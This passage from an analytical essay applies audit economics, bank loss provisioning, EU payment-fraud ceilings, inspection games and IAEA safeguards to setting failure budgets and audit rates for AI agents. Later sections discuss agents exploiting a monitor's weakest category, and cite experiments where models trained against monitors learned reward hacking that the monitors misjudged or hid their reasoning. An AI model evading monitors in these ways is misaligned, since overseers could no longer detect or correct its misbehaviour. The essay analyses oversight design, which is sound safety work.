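In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Auditing every project therefore reduced losses by less than a third. Auditors found violations in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. Some corruption probably also changed form, because project officials gave more jobs to their relatives when they expected an audit. An organisation can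 therefore audit everything and still have a high miss rate.

The audits were still worth their cost. They reduced theft by about $468 a village and cost $335, or $366 with the villagers' time. Olken thought an intermediate audit rate might do better, because the first audits may deter most of the theft that audits can deter. Suppose auditing half the villages achieved three-quarters of the reduction. Averaged over all villages, it would prevent about $350 of theft per village for about $170. Auditing the other half would cost another $170 but prevent only about $120 more, so those extra audits would not be worth their cost, even though auditing every village is worthwhile overall.

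Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials. Workers know whether they have been paid, but the loss from a thin layer of gravel is shared by the whole village.

### Stricter identity checks in Jharkhand

More checking can also harm the people it is meant to protect. The Indian state of Jharkhand distributes subsidised grain through local dealers, and in 2016 and 2017 it began requiring people to verify their identity by fingerprint. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied the change using a large randomised experiment and data from the reforms that followed. (Niehaus is the GiveDirectly board member.) It found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

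The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce corruption. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critical reply by Drèze and colleagues, explains why. By early 2017 about 20% of the grain was going missing in areas without the new check, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Much of the loss came from dealers who gave real people less than they were owed, which a fingerprint reader can't prevent. The reader also turns away people whose fingerprints it fails to read, such as manual workers and the elderly.

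The state also cancelled ration cards that people had not linked to their national identity number and counted this as a success against fraud. According to The Wire, the researchers found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. This is another example of the base-rate problem, because few of the cards were fake.

Corruption fell only after July 2017, when the state began comparing the grain it sent each dealer with the electronic record of what the dealer had handed out. It deducted the difference, including grain missing from earlier months, from the dealer's next delivery. Many dealers had already sold that grain, so they passed some of the shortage on to their customers. In the first month, 1.6 million more people received nothing. About half of the total cut in deliveries came out of people's rations, and the state abandoned the policy within four months.

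Both groups agree about the harm, but Muralidharan and colleagues see a trade-off between corruption and exclusion, while Drèze and colleagues see "pain without gain", because the fall in corruption was brief and came mostly from recovering grain stolen earlier. Drèze and colleagues also have a good argument that the trade-off is avoidable. Surveys put losses in Jharkhand at 80% to 85% in the 2000s, and the state had cut them to about 20% before it introduced fingerprint checks. It did this partly by computerising records and making sure people knew how much grain they were owed, and these measures reduced exclusion as well.

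### What carries over to AI agents

Aid organisations' experience suggests setting a budget for each place where failures could concentrate, as well as for the whole. Suppose fifteen bad actions by the AI fleet go undetected in a month, just within the fleet's ceiling, and all of them affect one customer whose agents took 10,000 actions. That customer's rate of undetected bad actions is 0.15%, a hundred times the fleet's average. The company would notice this if it set a separate ceiling for each customer and had some way of finding the undetected actions.

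One way is to ask the people affected. GiveDirectly calls recipients to check that their money arrived, and a company could contact a random sample of customers whose refunds or bookings an agent had handled. Their answers would not depend on the monitor's judgement. The South Kivu case also shows the value of records that nobody inside the system can alter. More monitors built on the same model may protect a company no better than GiveDirectly's five checks did.

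Exceptions need particular attention. GiveDirectly made one when it let staff register SIMs for convenience and safety, and Claude Code's auto mode makes one when it skips checks on edits to project files. Both were reasonable at the time. A company could list its exceptions and direct some of its audits at them.

The company should also decide in advance how much to switch off when it finds a serious failure. If one agent leaks a password, stopping every agent may do more harm than the leak, particularly once customers depend on them. Stopping only the actions that use passwords may be enough, if the company can identify those actions.

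The comparison is weaker in other ways. Less money went missing in Olken's villages because officials expected an audit, but the prospect of an audit may not deter an AI agent. Aid fraud is also fairly slow. The thieves in South Kivu needed five months of transfers to take the money, whereas an agent with the wrong permissions could copy a customer database in minutes, before a monthly audit could detect it.

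The most important difference is that losses from stolen aid are limited. Thieves could not take more than the $7 million that GiveDirectly had set aside for South Kivu. GiveDirectly recovered almost none of what they took, but it could raise more money and pay the families again. A company can limit an agent's payments in the same way, but it can't make a secret private again once the agent has leaked it, and the damage has no natural limit. Even in aid, the sum stolen is a poor measure of the harm. The mother of six was due about $1,350 over two years, and lost her family's land and her marriage when it didn't arrive.

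## What does loss provisioning in finance add?

Banks know that some of their loans will go bad, though not which ones, and they set money aside for those losses in advance. They also hold a second, usually much larger sum for rare years when far more borrowers default than normal. A failure budget stated as a monthly average corresponds only to the first sum. Finance adds a way to calculate the second, and a requirement to decide who covers the losses if both run out.

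### Expected loss

The standard formula appears in the Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), a guide to the international rules on how much capital banks must hold:

EL = PD × EAD × LGD.

EL is the expected loss over a year. PD is the probability of default, the chance that a borrower fails to repay during that year. EAD is the exposure at default, the amount the borrower owes when they default. LGD is the loss given default, the share of that amount the bank never gets back, even after selling any collateral.

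Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans of €100,000. Each has a 1% chance of defaulting in a given year, and the bank usually recovers 60% of the debt when one does. It expects ten defaults a year and loses €40,000 on each, so its expected annual loss is €400,000. The Committee treats this as an ordinary cost of lending, which a bank covers through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. About 0.4% extra interest on every loan would pay for it.

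The formula is useful for AI agents because it breaks the cost of a miss into parts. In the earlier example, a company accepted five undetected bad actions a month at an average cost of $10,000 each. Suppose each one puts $25,000 at risk and the company recovers 60%. The company could halve its expected loss by halving the number of misses, halving the amount an agent can put at risk, or recovering 80% instead of 60%. Reducing the amount at risk is often the easiest to verify, because an engineer can check a spending limit directly.

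### How provisions grow as loans worsen

IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loans and other financial assets, requires a bank to make a provision for expected losses as soon as it issues a loan, and to increase the provision if the borrower gets into difficulty. Under the previous standard, a bank recorded a loss only once it had evidence that the loss had happened. EIMF's *IFRS Decoded #3* sets out the three stages of provisioning under IFRS 9.

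| Stage | State of the loan | What the provision covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performing normally | Losses from defaults in the next 12 months |
| 2 | Much riskier than when the bank made it | Losses from defaults over the loan's whole remaining life |
| 3 | Credit-impaired, for example in default | Lifetime losses, with interest counted only on the net amount |

BDO's *IFRS 9 could lead to earlier (and frequently greater) impairment recognition* clarifies that the stage 1 figure is the part of the lifetime loss that comes from defaults possible within 12 months. It therefore includes money the bank would lose after the 12 months because of those defaults.

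In the example, each loan starts with a provision of €400. Suppose 50 borrowers fall behind, and the bank now puts each one's chance of ever defaulting at 20%. The provision on each of their loans rises to €8,000, and the total nearly doubles, from €400,000 to €780,000, before anyone has defaulted.

Banks might be tempted to delay moving loans into stage 2, because larger provisions reduce their profits. The standard presumes that a loan belongs in stage 2 once payments are more than 30 days overdue, according to ACCA, a professional body for accountants. A bank can rebut that presumption, and it can move a loan back to stage 1 if the borrower's position improves.

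A company could treat its agents similarly. An agent would move to stage 2 when its developer updated the model, when its monitor began missing more planted test cases, or when customer complaints passed a set number. The company would then audit the agent more heavily and estimate the losses from it over the whole time the company expects to use that version, including harm that surfaces later. The triggers should be as hard to dispute as a payment that is 30 days late. A model update is a good trigger because everyone can agree on whether it has happened.

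The staging works less well for sudden failures. Many borrowers miss a payment or two before they default, but an agent can leak a customer database without any earlier sign of trouble.

### Unexpected loss and the thousand-year year

The €400,000 is an average, and some years are much worse. The Basel Committee calls losses above the expected level "unexpected losses". Banks know that such losses will occur now and then, but not when or how large. Interest can't cover all of them, because the market won't support rates that high, so banks hold capital. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before they reach the bank's creditors.

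The Committee considers it inefficient for a bank to hold enough capital to survive the failure of every loan, because that event is so unlikely and the money has better uses. Its rules instead base capital on how often supervisors "are willing to accept" that a bank becomes insolvent. They fix the confidence level at 99.9% over a year, so losses should exceed a bank's capital on average once in a thousand years. The Committee acknowledges that 99.9% may seem rather high, but says it chose the figure partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates.

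This is an explicit risk acceptance criterion, and it differs from a budget for bad loans. A bank can have many more defaults than expected and still meet the criterion if it has the capital to absorb them. The Basel rules have changed in many details since 2005, but in August 2026 the framework on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website still separated unexpected losses from expected ones.

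Losses beyond the capital make up a third layer. They fall on the bank's creditors, on deposit insurers, and sometimes on taxpayers.

### Why correlation matters

If the 1,000 loans defaulted independently, the worst year in a thousand would have about 21 defaults instead of ten. But a recession hurts many borrowers at once, and the Basel rules account for this with the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek's formula.

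In Vasicek's model, each borrower's assets depend on two random numbers:

A = √R × Z + √(1 − R) × e.

Z is the state of the economy, which is the same for all borrowers, and e is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution. R is the correlation between any two borrowers' assets. At R = 0 only a borrower's own luck matters, and at R = 1 all borrowers do equally well or badly.

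A borrower defaults if A falls below a threshold. For a 1% chance of default, that threshold is −2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below −2.33 about 1% of the time. To find the share of borrowers who default in the thousand-year bad year, set Z to its one-in-a-thousand low, which is −3.09. The share is then

N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)],

where N is the standard normal distribution function and G is its inverse. With a PD of 1% and an R of 0.2, this gives

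N[(−2.326 + 0.447 × 3.090) / 0.894] = N(−1.056) ≈ 14.6%.

The bank would have about 146 defaults in that year and lose €5.8 million. It has already provided for €0.4 million, so it needs another €5.4 million of capital. If the loans were independent, the expected loss would be the same, but the bank would need about €0.4 million of capital.

| Correlation R | Where the Basel note uses it | Expected defaults per 1,000 loans | Defaults in the thousand-year bad year |
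|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Credit cards and similar lending | 10 | 41 |
| 0.15 | Home mortgages | 10 | 110 |
| 0.2 | Close to the figure for a large company with a 1% PD | 10 | 146 |
| 0.5 | Not used | 10 | 421 |

The last row may be closest to what many AI companies face. Suppose a company runs agents for 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. It expects ten failures a year. If every agent uses the same model and so shares its weaknesses, a bad year could bring hundreds. There seems to be no published estimate of R for AI agents, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

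The Basel Committee also warns that each default may cost more in a bad year, because collateral loses value in a recession. If the bank recovered 50% instead of 60%, the 146 defaults would cost €7.3 million. A widespread AI failure could also raise the cost per company, because thousands of companies would need the same few specialists to repair their systems.

### What 2008 showed about calm years

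Correlation estimates based on calm years can fail badly, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders, rating agencies and investors had relied largely on decades in which American house prices fell in some regions but not across the whole country. Securities that pooled mortgages from many states therefore looked well diversified. When prices fell nationwide, borrowers in different states defaulted together, and many securities with the highest ratings lost much of their value. Governments had to rescue banks whose capital could not absorb the losses.

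Vasicek's formula shows roughly how much such an error matters. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2, but the bank estimates 0.05 from a quiet period. It will then prepare for 47 defaults in a one-in-a-thousand bad year instead of 146. Defaults will exceed 47 about once every 31 years, so the bank will have met a standard of about 97% while thinking it has met 99.9%.

Quiet periods are also common when correlation is high. With the same PD of 1% and R of 0.2, defaults are below average in about seven years out of ten. In the median year, fewer than five of the 1,000 borrowers default. The average of ten defaults a year depends heavily on a few very bad years, which a short record may not include. Companies have used AI agents at scale for only a few years, so a good record to date is weak evidence about either the average or the tail.

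### The EU's fraud budget for payments

European law contains a budget much closer to the kind an AI company might write. When someone pays online, the payment provider must normally apply "strong customer authentication", which requires at least two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. This check stops some fraud but takes time and loses some sales. The law therefore lets a provider skip it on payments the provider considers low-risk, as long as the provider's fraud rate is low enough.

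The consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, sets these ceilings:

| Largest payment that may skip the check | Fraud ceiling for card payments | Fraud ceiling for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For a provider that handles €1 billion of online card payments in a quarter, the three ceilings for cards allow fraud of €1.3 million, €600,000 and €100,000. A provider with a fraud rate of 0.08% may skip the check on payments of up to €100 but not on larger ones. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that only the provider's own fraud rate has to meet the ceiling, not the rates of other firms involved in the payment.

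The law defines the rate as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same type over a rolling 90 days. It includes both payments that went through the full check and those that skipped it. Money that the provider later recovers still counts as fraud, so a provider can't meet the ceiling just by getting money back. Auditors must review the calculation.

A provider that exceeds a ceiling must report this to its regulator immediately and explain how it will bring the rate down. It loses the exemption for that size of payment only after two consecutive quarters above the ceiling, and can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the ceiling. This avoids punishing a provider for one unlucky quarter, but excess fraud can continue for six months.

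Such a slow response is tolerable mainly because no payment under the exemption can exceed €500. The provider must also score each payment in real time, and can't skip the check if it finds malware, an unusual location or abnormal spending. A company that copied only the ceiling would leave out the more important part of the rule, the limit on each payment. An agent that can issue refunds of up to €100 could reasonably run with light checks for a quarter while its measured failure rate stayed low, but an agent that can delete a production database would need closer checks even if its average failure rate were just as low.

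Payment fraud is also easier to measure than AI misbehaviour. Customers read their statements and have a strong reason to report payments they did not make, because they want their money back. An AI company that counted only the misbehaviour its monitor detected could qualify for lighter oversight by using a worse monitor.

The ceilings are still in force, but a new EU Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors approved the deal in April. The Council adopted its position in October by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the final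 vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force.

The agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026) still allows exemptions based on a provider's risk analysis, but omits the ceilings. It leaves the conditions and the method for calculating fraud rates to technical standards, which the EBA must draft within a year after the regulation enters into force. The current numbers may therefore change.

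Two other provisions would suit AI agents. If a customer loses money and the provider can't show that anyone monitored the payment, the provider must refund it. A similar rule for agents would make a company pay for damage from any action it couldn't prove it had checked, giving it a good reason to keep complete logs. The regulation also delays increases in a customer's spending limit, by four hours unless the customer changes the setting, so that a fraudster can't raise the limit and empty the account at once. A company could delay increases in an agent's permissions for the same reason.

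### Is there enough loss data?

Banks can estimate the probability of default because they find out when a borrower stops paying, and the Basel Committee could draw on years of default and loss records from supervisors in several countries. An AI company has much less data, since its misses go unrecorded and each model update makes its older records out of date.

Insurers have the same difficulty. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that insurers can't follow their usual practice of offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data improve. The length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so a model based on past claims will always lag behind. The worst incidents also seem to be getting more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

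The report proposes using test results in place of claims data. An insurer would test an agent before covering it, much as cyber insurers can use simulated attacks on a client's network, and would charge less if the agent performed well. The report also recommends a shared database of incidents and compulsory disclosure of severe ones. These proposals are sensible, but test scores have the weaknesses described earlier, including that some models can tell a test from real use. An insurer that relied on test scores alone could charge too little for every policy at once.

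*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) suggests pricing insurance policies using records of what agents do, along with where they work and how much their customers stand to lose. Companies have far more of these records than they have insurance claims. But if nobody has recognised the bad actions in the records, the price will be too low, just as a count of detected misbehaviour is too low because it omits what went undetected.

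For now, a company can calculate an expected loss for common, cheap failures such as mistaken refunds, where it has many cases and customer complaints to work from. For rare failures, it would be guessing at both PD and R.

### Can a reserve repair the harm?

A provision works well for a bank because the loss and the provision are both money. If an agent sends $500 to the wrong supplier, a company with a reserve can make up the loss completely. It can also pay someone to rebuild a deleted database, although the customer may lose several days of work. If an agent publishes medical records, the company can compensate the patients but can't make the records private again. LGD isn't useful in that case because it measures what the company pays rather than what the patients have lost.

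Capital also protects different people than the ones an AI agent is likely to harm. The Basel Committee describes it as a buffer for a bank's debt holders. A company that sets aside $600,000 a year for its agents' mistakes makes its own bankruptcy less likely, but the money reaches victims only if they know what happened and claim it.

A reserve therefore makes sense for severity classes where money can repair the harm and victims are easy to find. For other classes, the company should spend the money on prevention.

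### Who holds the capital?

Supervisors require banks to hold capital against unexpected losses. Companies that run AI agents seem to have no general equivalent, so the second layer depends on whatever savings and insurance they happen to have. Trout and colleagues report that most insured AI risk today sits in "silent coverage", where ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability may cover an agent's actions because nobody thought to exclude them. Insurers have not charged for this risk, and some are now adding exclusions.

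Insurers also may not know how well their clients manage their AI agents. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's of London underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

Correlated failures are the bigger problem. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If an insurer has thousands of clients, a fault in one provider's model could affect a third of them in the same week, even if they are in different industries. Expecting the mix of industries to spread the risk is much the same mistake as expecting a pool of mortgages to be safe because they come from many states.

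The report recommends that insurers exclude losses they can't currently insure, such as those from failures of an upstream model provider. This is reasonable for the insurers, who could otherwise go bankrupt, but it leaves their clients without cover for the kind of bad year that capital is supposed to absorb. Such a policy covers a company for its agents' ordinary mistakes, most of which the company could have paid for anyway. Some AI suppliers promise to indemnify their customers, but a supplier whose model had a fault would face all those claims at once.

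Trout and colleagues are still optimistic that companies could buy cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on standards, data and catastrophe models. Their lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, which is a reason for some caution about the forecast, although they openly acknowledge how poorly prepared the industry is.

According to the report, ordinary insurance is unlikely to be enough for losses that would affect society as a whole. It suggests a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers it covers, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. It also warns that insurers could make a disaster worse by withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when construction projects stalled and aircraft stayed on the ground. In the report's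 worst case, an AI failure that did $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output.

A government backstop would make taxpayers cover the third layer, as the bank rescues did in 2008. In banking, this is a large part of the case for letting supervisors, rather than the banks, choose the 99.9%. Shareholders of a bank or an AI company can lose no more than they have invested, so they have little reason to care how far losses go beyond that. If the public will pay for the worst years, it should have a say, through a regulator, in how rare those years must be.

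## What changes when the agent responds to being checked?

The marginal rule for audits assumes that misbehaviour is a fixed share of actions, like defects from a factory, so an audit is useful only for the misbehaviour it finds. If an agent takes the chance of detection into account, audits can also prevent misbehaviour, as they did when Indonesian officials knew that auditors were coming. But such an agent will also favour whatever the auditors check least, so a miss rate measured on honest mistakes may be far too low.

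Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes an inspector with limited resources who checks whether someone follows rules they may gain by breaking. It distinguishes this from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically. Most of the agent misbehaviour described so far, such as deleting the wrong files out of overeagerness, looks like a quality control problem, but a company can't assume that all future misbehaviour will be.

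### The deterrence condition

The field began with arms control research in the 1960s, and Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey it. In the simplest version, the inspected party (here, the agent) either obeys or violates a rule, and the inspector either audits or doesn't. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys | 0 | 0 |
| Agent violates | −f | g |

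The gain from an unseen violation is g, and f is the penalty if an audit catches it. If the inspector audits with probability a, a violation brings the agent (1 − a)g − af on average. This is negative, so that misbehaviour does not pay, when

a > g/(g + f).

If the penalty is nine times the gain, the inspector needs to audit just over 10% of actions. If it is 99 times the gain, just over 1% is enough.

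The condition doesn't include the base rate or the damage. For the fleet of agents, auditing a random 10% of actions means 100,000 audits a month, which cost $200,000. If misbehaviour is a fixed share of actions, those audits find about one of the ten bad actions that the monitor missed, and would usually fail the marginal rule. But if the agents respond to the audit rate, the same audits could prevent nearly all deliberate misbehaviour while finding nothing.

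Auditors also miss violations. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a probability λ that an inspection catches the violator. To deter violations, the audit rate must then exceed g/(g + f) divided by λ. If the penalty is nine times the gain, auditors who catch 80% of violations must check more than 12.5% of actions. Auditors as inattentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6%, would have to check about 74%. If they caught less than 10%, even auditing every action would not deter violations.

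Repeated audits help when a violation lasts. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 data controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in them. The chance of catching a given fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. A faulty control is still there the following year, but an agent can leak a file in seconds, so the auditor may have only one chance to catch the leak in the log.

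In an experiment on compliance with regulations, Cason and Gangadharan (2006, *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage*) found that violations rose when complying became more expensive, as theory predicts, but did not jump from none to all at the predicted threshold. An audit rate barely above g/(g + f) would therefore probably leave some violations, so a cautious inspector would add a margin.

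### Why audits should be unpredictable

The audit probability has to exceed the threshold for every action the agent might choose. A company that audits everything on Mondays and nothing on other days checks about 14% of actions, but deters nothing from Tuesday to Sunday. Targeted audits have a similar weakness, because an agent that could predict the ranking would misbehave among the 986,000 actions that the company left unaudited in the earlier example. The company therefore needs some random audits there too.

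A fixed quota can also become predictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an inspected party who can count them. Once the inspections run out, the inspected party can violate without being caught. If the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the penalty equals the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in the first period with a probability of only one third, because using the inspection then leaves the second period unchecked.

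A team with a quota of 10,000 audits a month could run out by the 20th, leaving later actions unaudited. It is safer to give every action an independent 1% chance of an audit and let the total vary. With a million actions a month, the total would be between about 9,800 and 10,200 in 19 months out of 20.

### The inspector's temptation to stop

If frequent audits make the agent behave perfectly, the inspector is paying for audits that find nothing and would save money by stopping. But if the inspector stops, the agent benefits from misbehaving again. Neither "always audit" nor "never audit" is stable, so without a binding commitment, the inspector ends up choosing at random whether to audit, and the agent whether to misbehave.

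In equilibrium, the chance of a violation, h, equals c/V, where c is the cost of an audit and V is the damage from a violation. By the marginal rule, an inspector who decides afresh each time audits only if hV is at least c. If h were below c/V, the inspector would stop auditing and violations would increase. If h were above c/V, the inspector would audit everything and violations would fall.

If an audit costs $2 and each violation does $10,000 of damage, the violation rate is one action in 5,000. If we leave out the monitor, a fleet taking a million actions a month would commit 200 violations. Auditors checking 10% of actions would stop 20 of them, and the other 180 would do $1.8 million of damage.

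An inspector who can commit to an audit rate in advance does much better. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to the threshold rate, using a random device that the other side can trust, the other side's best reply is to obey. The fleet's company would still spend about $200,000 on audits but avoid the $1.8 million of damage. The organisational difficulty is defending a budget for 100,000 audits a month that never find anything. Building the random draw into the software and requiring outside approval to lower the rate would make that easier.

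*Availability of AI tools and their effect on the auditing process* (Schöndube and Schöndube-Pirchegger, 2025) models a financial auditor who gains an AI tool for assessing a client's internal controls. Managers commit less fraud, but the auditor also works less hard, and the total probability of undetected fraud stays the same. In the basic model, without the tool, that probability depends on the cost and effectiveness of the auditor's effort and on what the auditor loses if someone else later discovers the fraud, but not on the manager's penalty. The paper is preliminary and its model is very simple, but the result suggests making companies pay more for the misbehaviour they miss.

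### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to plan its inspections around states that may be hiding nuclear material. It checks that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. The current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The glossary also gives estimates of how long a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon.

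| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component, which covers the loss of a significant quantity over an accounting period, and a timeliness component, which requires periodic checks for a sudden diversion. Inspectors need to notice missing material sooner if the state could use it faster.

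The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, and generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a small value such as 1%. Its formula for the number of items to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted probability of missing the diversion, and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain the quantity in question. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. A state would have to empty four to get 8 kg. Inspectors need to check six containers for a 20% chance of finding an empty one, 16 for a 50% chance and 44 for a 90% chance.

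The actual chance of detection can be lower, because a measurement may not reveal that material is missing. A state could also take 80 g from every container. Inspectors would then need more precise measurements rather than a bigger sample, so the IAEA plans separately for items with most, some or only a little of their material missing.

The IAEA does not derive these figures from the deterrence condition, since it can't know what a state would gain from a bomb or lose if inspectors caught it. Its glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". By the formula above, a 20% chance of detection deters a state only if the penalty is more than four times the gain, while a 90% chance deters it if the penalty is more than a ninth of the gain. Avenhaus and Krieger object to setting a single detection probability for states with different incentives. They quote the statistician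 Carl Bennett, who said that officials who tried to do so were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

Even so, the IAEA's way of stating a goal suits AI agents, because the goal can be set without knowing the base rate of violations. It applies to the case where a state diverts enough material for a bomb, however unlikely that is. A company could similarly require a 90% chance of detecting within ten minutes that an agent has copied its customer database, and could test this with planted cases even if no agent had ever tried it.

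### What is a penalty for an AI agent?

An agent has no money to lose, and one that misreads an instruction isn't weighing gains against penalties. But a developer can use detected cases to retrain the agent or withdraw it.

Withdrawing an agent prevents it from doing further harm, even if the threat of withdrawal deters nothing. Withdrawal is also unusually thorough, since one detection can lead the company to withdraw every copy. Auditors who check 1% of actions have a 1% chance of catching a violation that one copy commits once, but they will almost certainly catch at least one case if 1,000 copies each commit it once.

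Retraining can resemble the inspection game even if the agent doesn't fear being penalised. In reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, the developer can deduct points when a monitor detects cheating. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this with a small model on coding tasks. With a simulated monitor that made random errors 10% of the time, honest attempts scored higher on average than cheating, at about 1.25 points versus 0.8.

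Realistic monitors did worse. When Wong and colleagues applied them straightforwardly, most training runs still ended in cheating, and the model learned to produce answers that the monitors misjudged. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which penalising a model for what a monitor found in its written reasoning could make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the cheating. More careful designs helped in two other settings, sometimes returning misbehaviour to its level before training. Penalties can therefore reduce misbehaviour or teach an agent to avoid detection, and a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of which would happen.

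A falling detection count doesn't prove that an agent is misbehaving less. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a model against two related monitors, with three runs for each. In every run the median suspicion score ended at zero, but the share of answers that cheated ranged from 9% to 94%. Both experiments used small models in artificial settings, so their rates may not apply to commercial agents. Even so, a company that retrains an agent on detected cases should measure the result with a check that wasn't used in the training.

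### Worst-case and average miss rates

Suppose the fleet's misbehaviour falls into ten equally common kinds. The monitor misses 5% of cases in nine of them and 55% in the tenth, so its average miss rate is 10%. If the agents make honest mistakes, ten of the month's 100 bad actions get through. Agents that know the monitor's weakness and are trying to avoid detection would use only the tenth kind, and 55 of the 100 would get through.

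The company can use the average rate to budget for ordinary mistakes, multiplying it by a measured base rate and an average loss. Using 55% for these mistakes would waste money on audits. For deliberate and severe misbehaviour, the company needs the worst-case rate. It shouldn't multiply that rate by a base rate from past mistakes, because an agent that has never misbehaved deliberately may still do so when the opportunity is good enough. This budget should instead limit the chance that an attempt succeeds, as the IAEA's goals do.

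AI control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold against an AI system that was trying to defeat them. Testers generally assume a worst-case agent and a fixed audit budget, but they can only measure the worst behavior they manage to produce, so the true worst case may be worse.

Monitors can also rank differently on the two rates. A monitor that misses a random 30% of every kind of misbehaviour has a worst-case rate of 30%, while one that misses 10% overall, because it misses every case of one kind and nothing else, has a worst-case rate of 100%. Wong and colleagues found something similar in training, where simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

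### Should a company publish its audit rate?

Audits deter the other side only if it knows about them, which is a strong argument for publishing the audit procedures. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector announces its procedures and conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, the other side will then obey the rules. Publication also makes it harder for a company to quietly cut its audits after a few months without findings.

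On the other hand, if the published rate is below the threshold, a potential violator can work out that misbehaviour is worth the risk, whereas secrecy might lead it to overestimate that risk. *Commitment versus Flexibility* points out that commitment has drawbacks as well as benefits for an enforcer, who may sometimes do better by responding to what offenders have already done. A company that has promised to divide its audits in a fixed way can't easily move them when a new kind of failure appears.

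The best compromise is probably to publish a minimum checking rate for each severity class but keep secret which cases will be checked. The IAEA does something close to this. Its glossary lists the usual detection probabilities, but its inspection plans for each country are internal documents. It normally gives at least a day's notice of routine inspections at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but it may make some random inspections without notice.

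Keeping the audit rate secret matters least for the actions where a violation would do the most harm, because the company can often audit all of them, as it could with the fleet's irreversible actions. If the rate is 100%, publishing it doesn't help an agent avoid audits.

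## When is any nonzero budget catastrophic?

A budget that allows a certain number of failures is catastrophic when a single failure could do more damage than anyone can recover from. A company can accept five mistaken refunds a month because it can cover the loss. If it also accepted one destroyed power grid per century, it would be planning for a disaster, even though the yearly average would be low. For actions that could cause such a failure, it needs to cap the probability that the failure happens even once.

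Averages are a poor guide to harm in four situations. The simplest is when nobody can undo the harm. If an agent erases the only copy of a research archive, years of good behaviour will not restore it. Another is when a single event can cost more than everything the budget protects is worth. A trading firm with $50 million of capital can afford to lose $50,000 a month to its agents' mistakes, but not $400 million on one order.

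Failures may also happen at the same time. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the example of the 19th-century potato famine. Farmers had planted nearly identical potatoes, so a disease that could kill one plant could kill almost all of them. Finally, the harm may happen faster than anyone can react. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, points out that an agent can delete a live database or publish a password with a single tool call.

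Irreversibility alone does not rule out a nonzero failure budget. A company cannot unsend a mistaken email to a customer, for example, but it can survive thousands of them.

### Small risks, repeated

If each action has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n independent actions is

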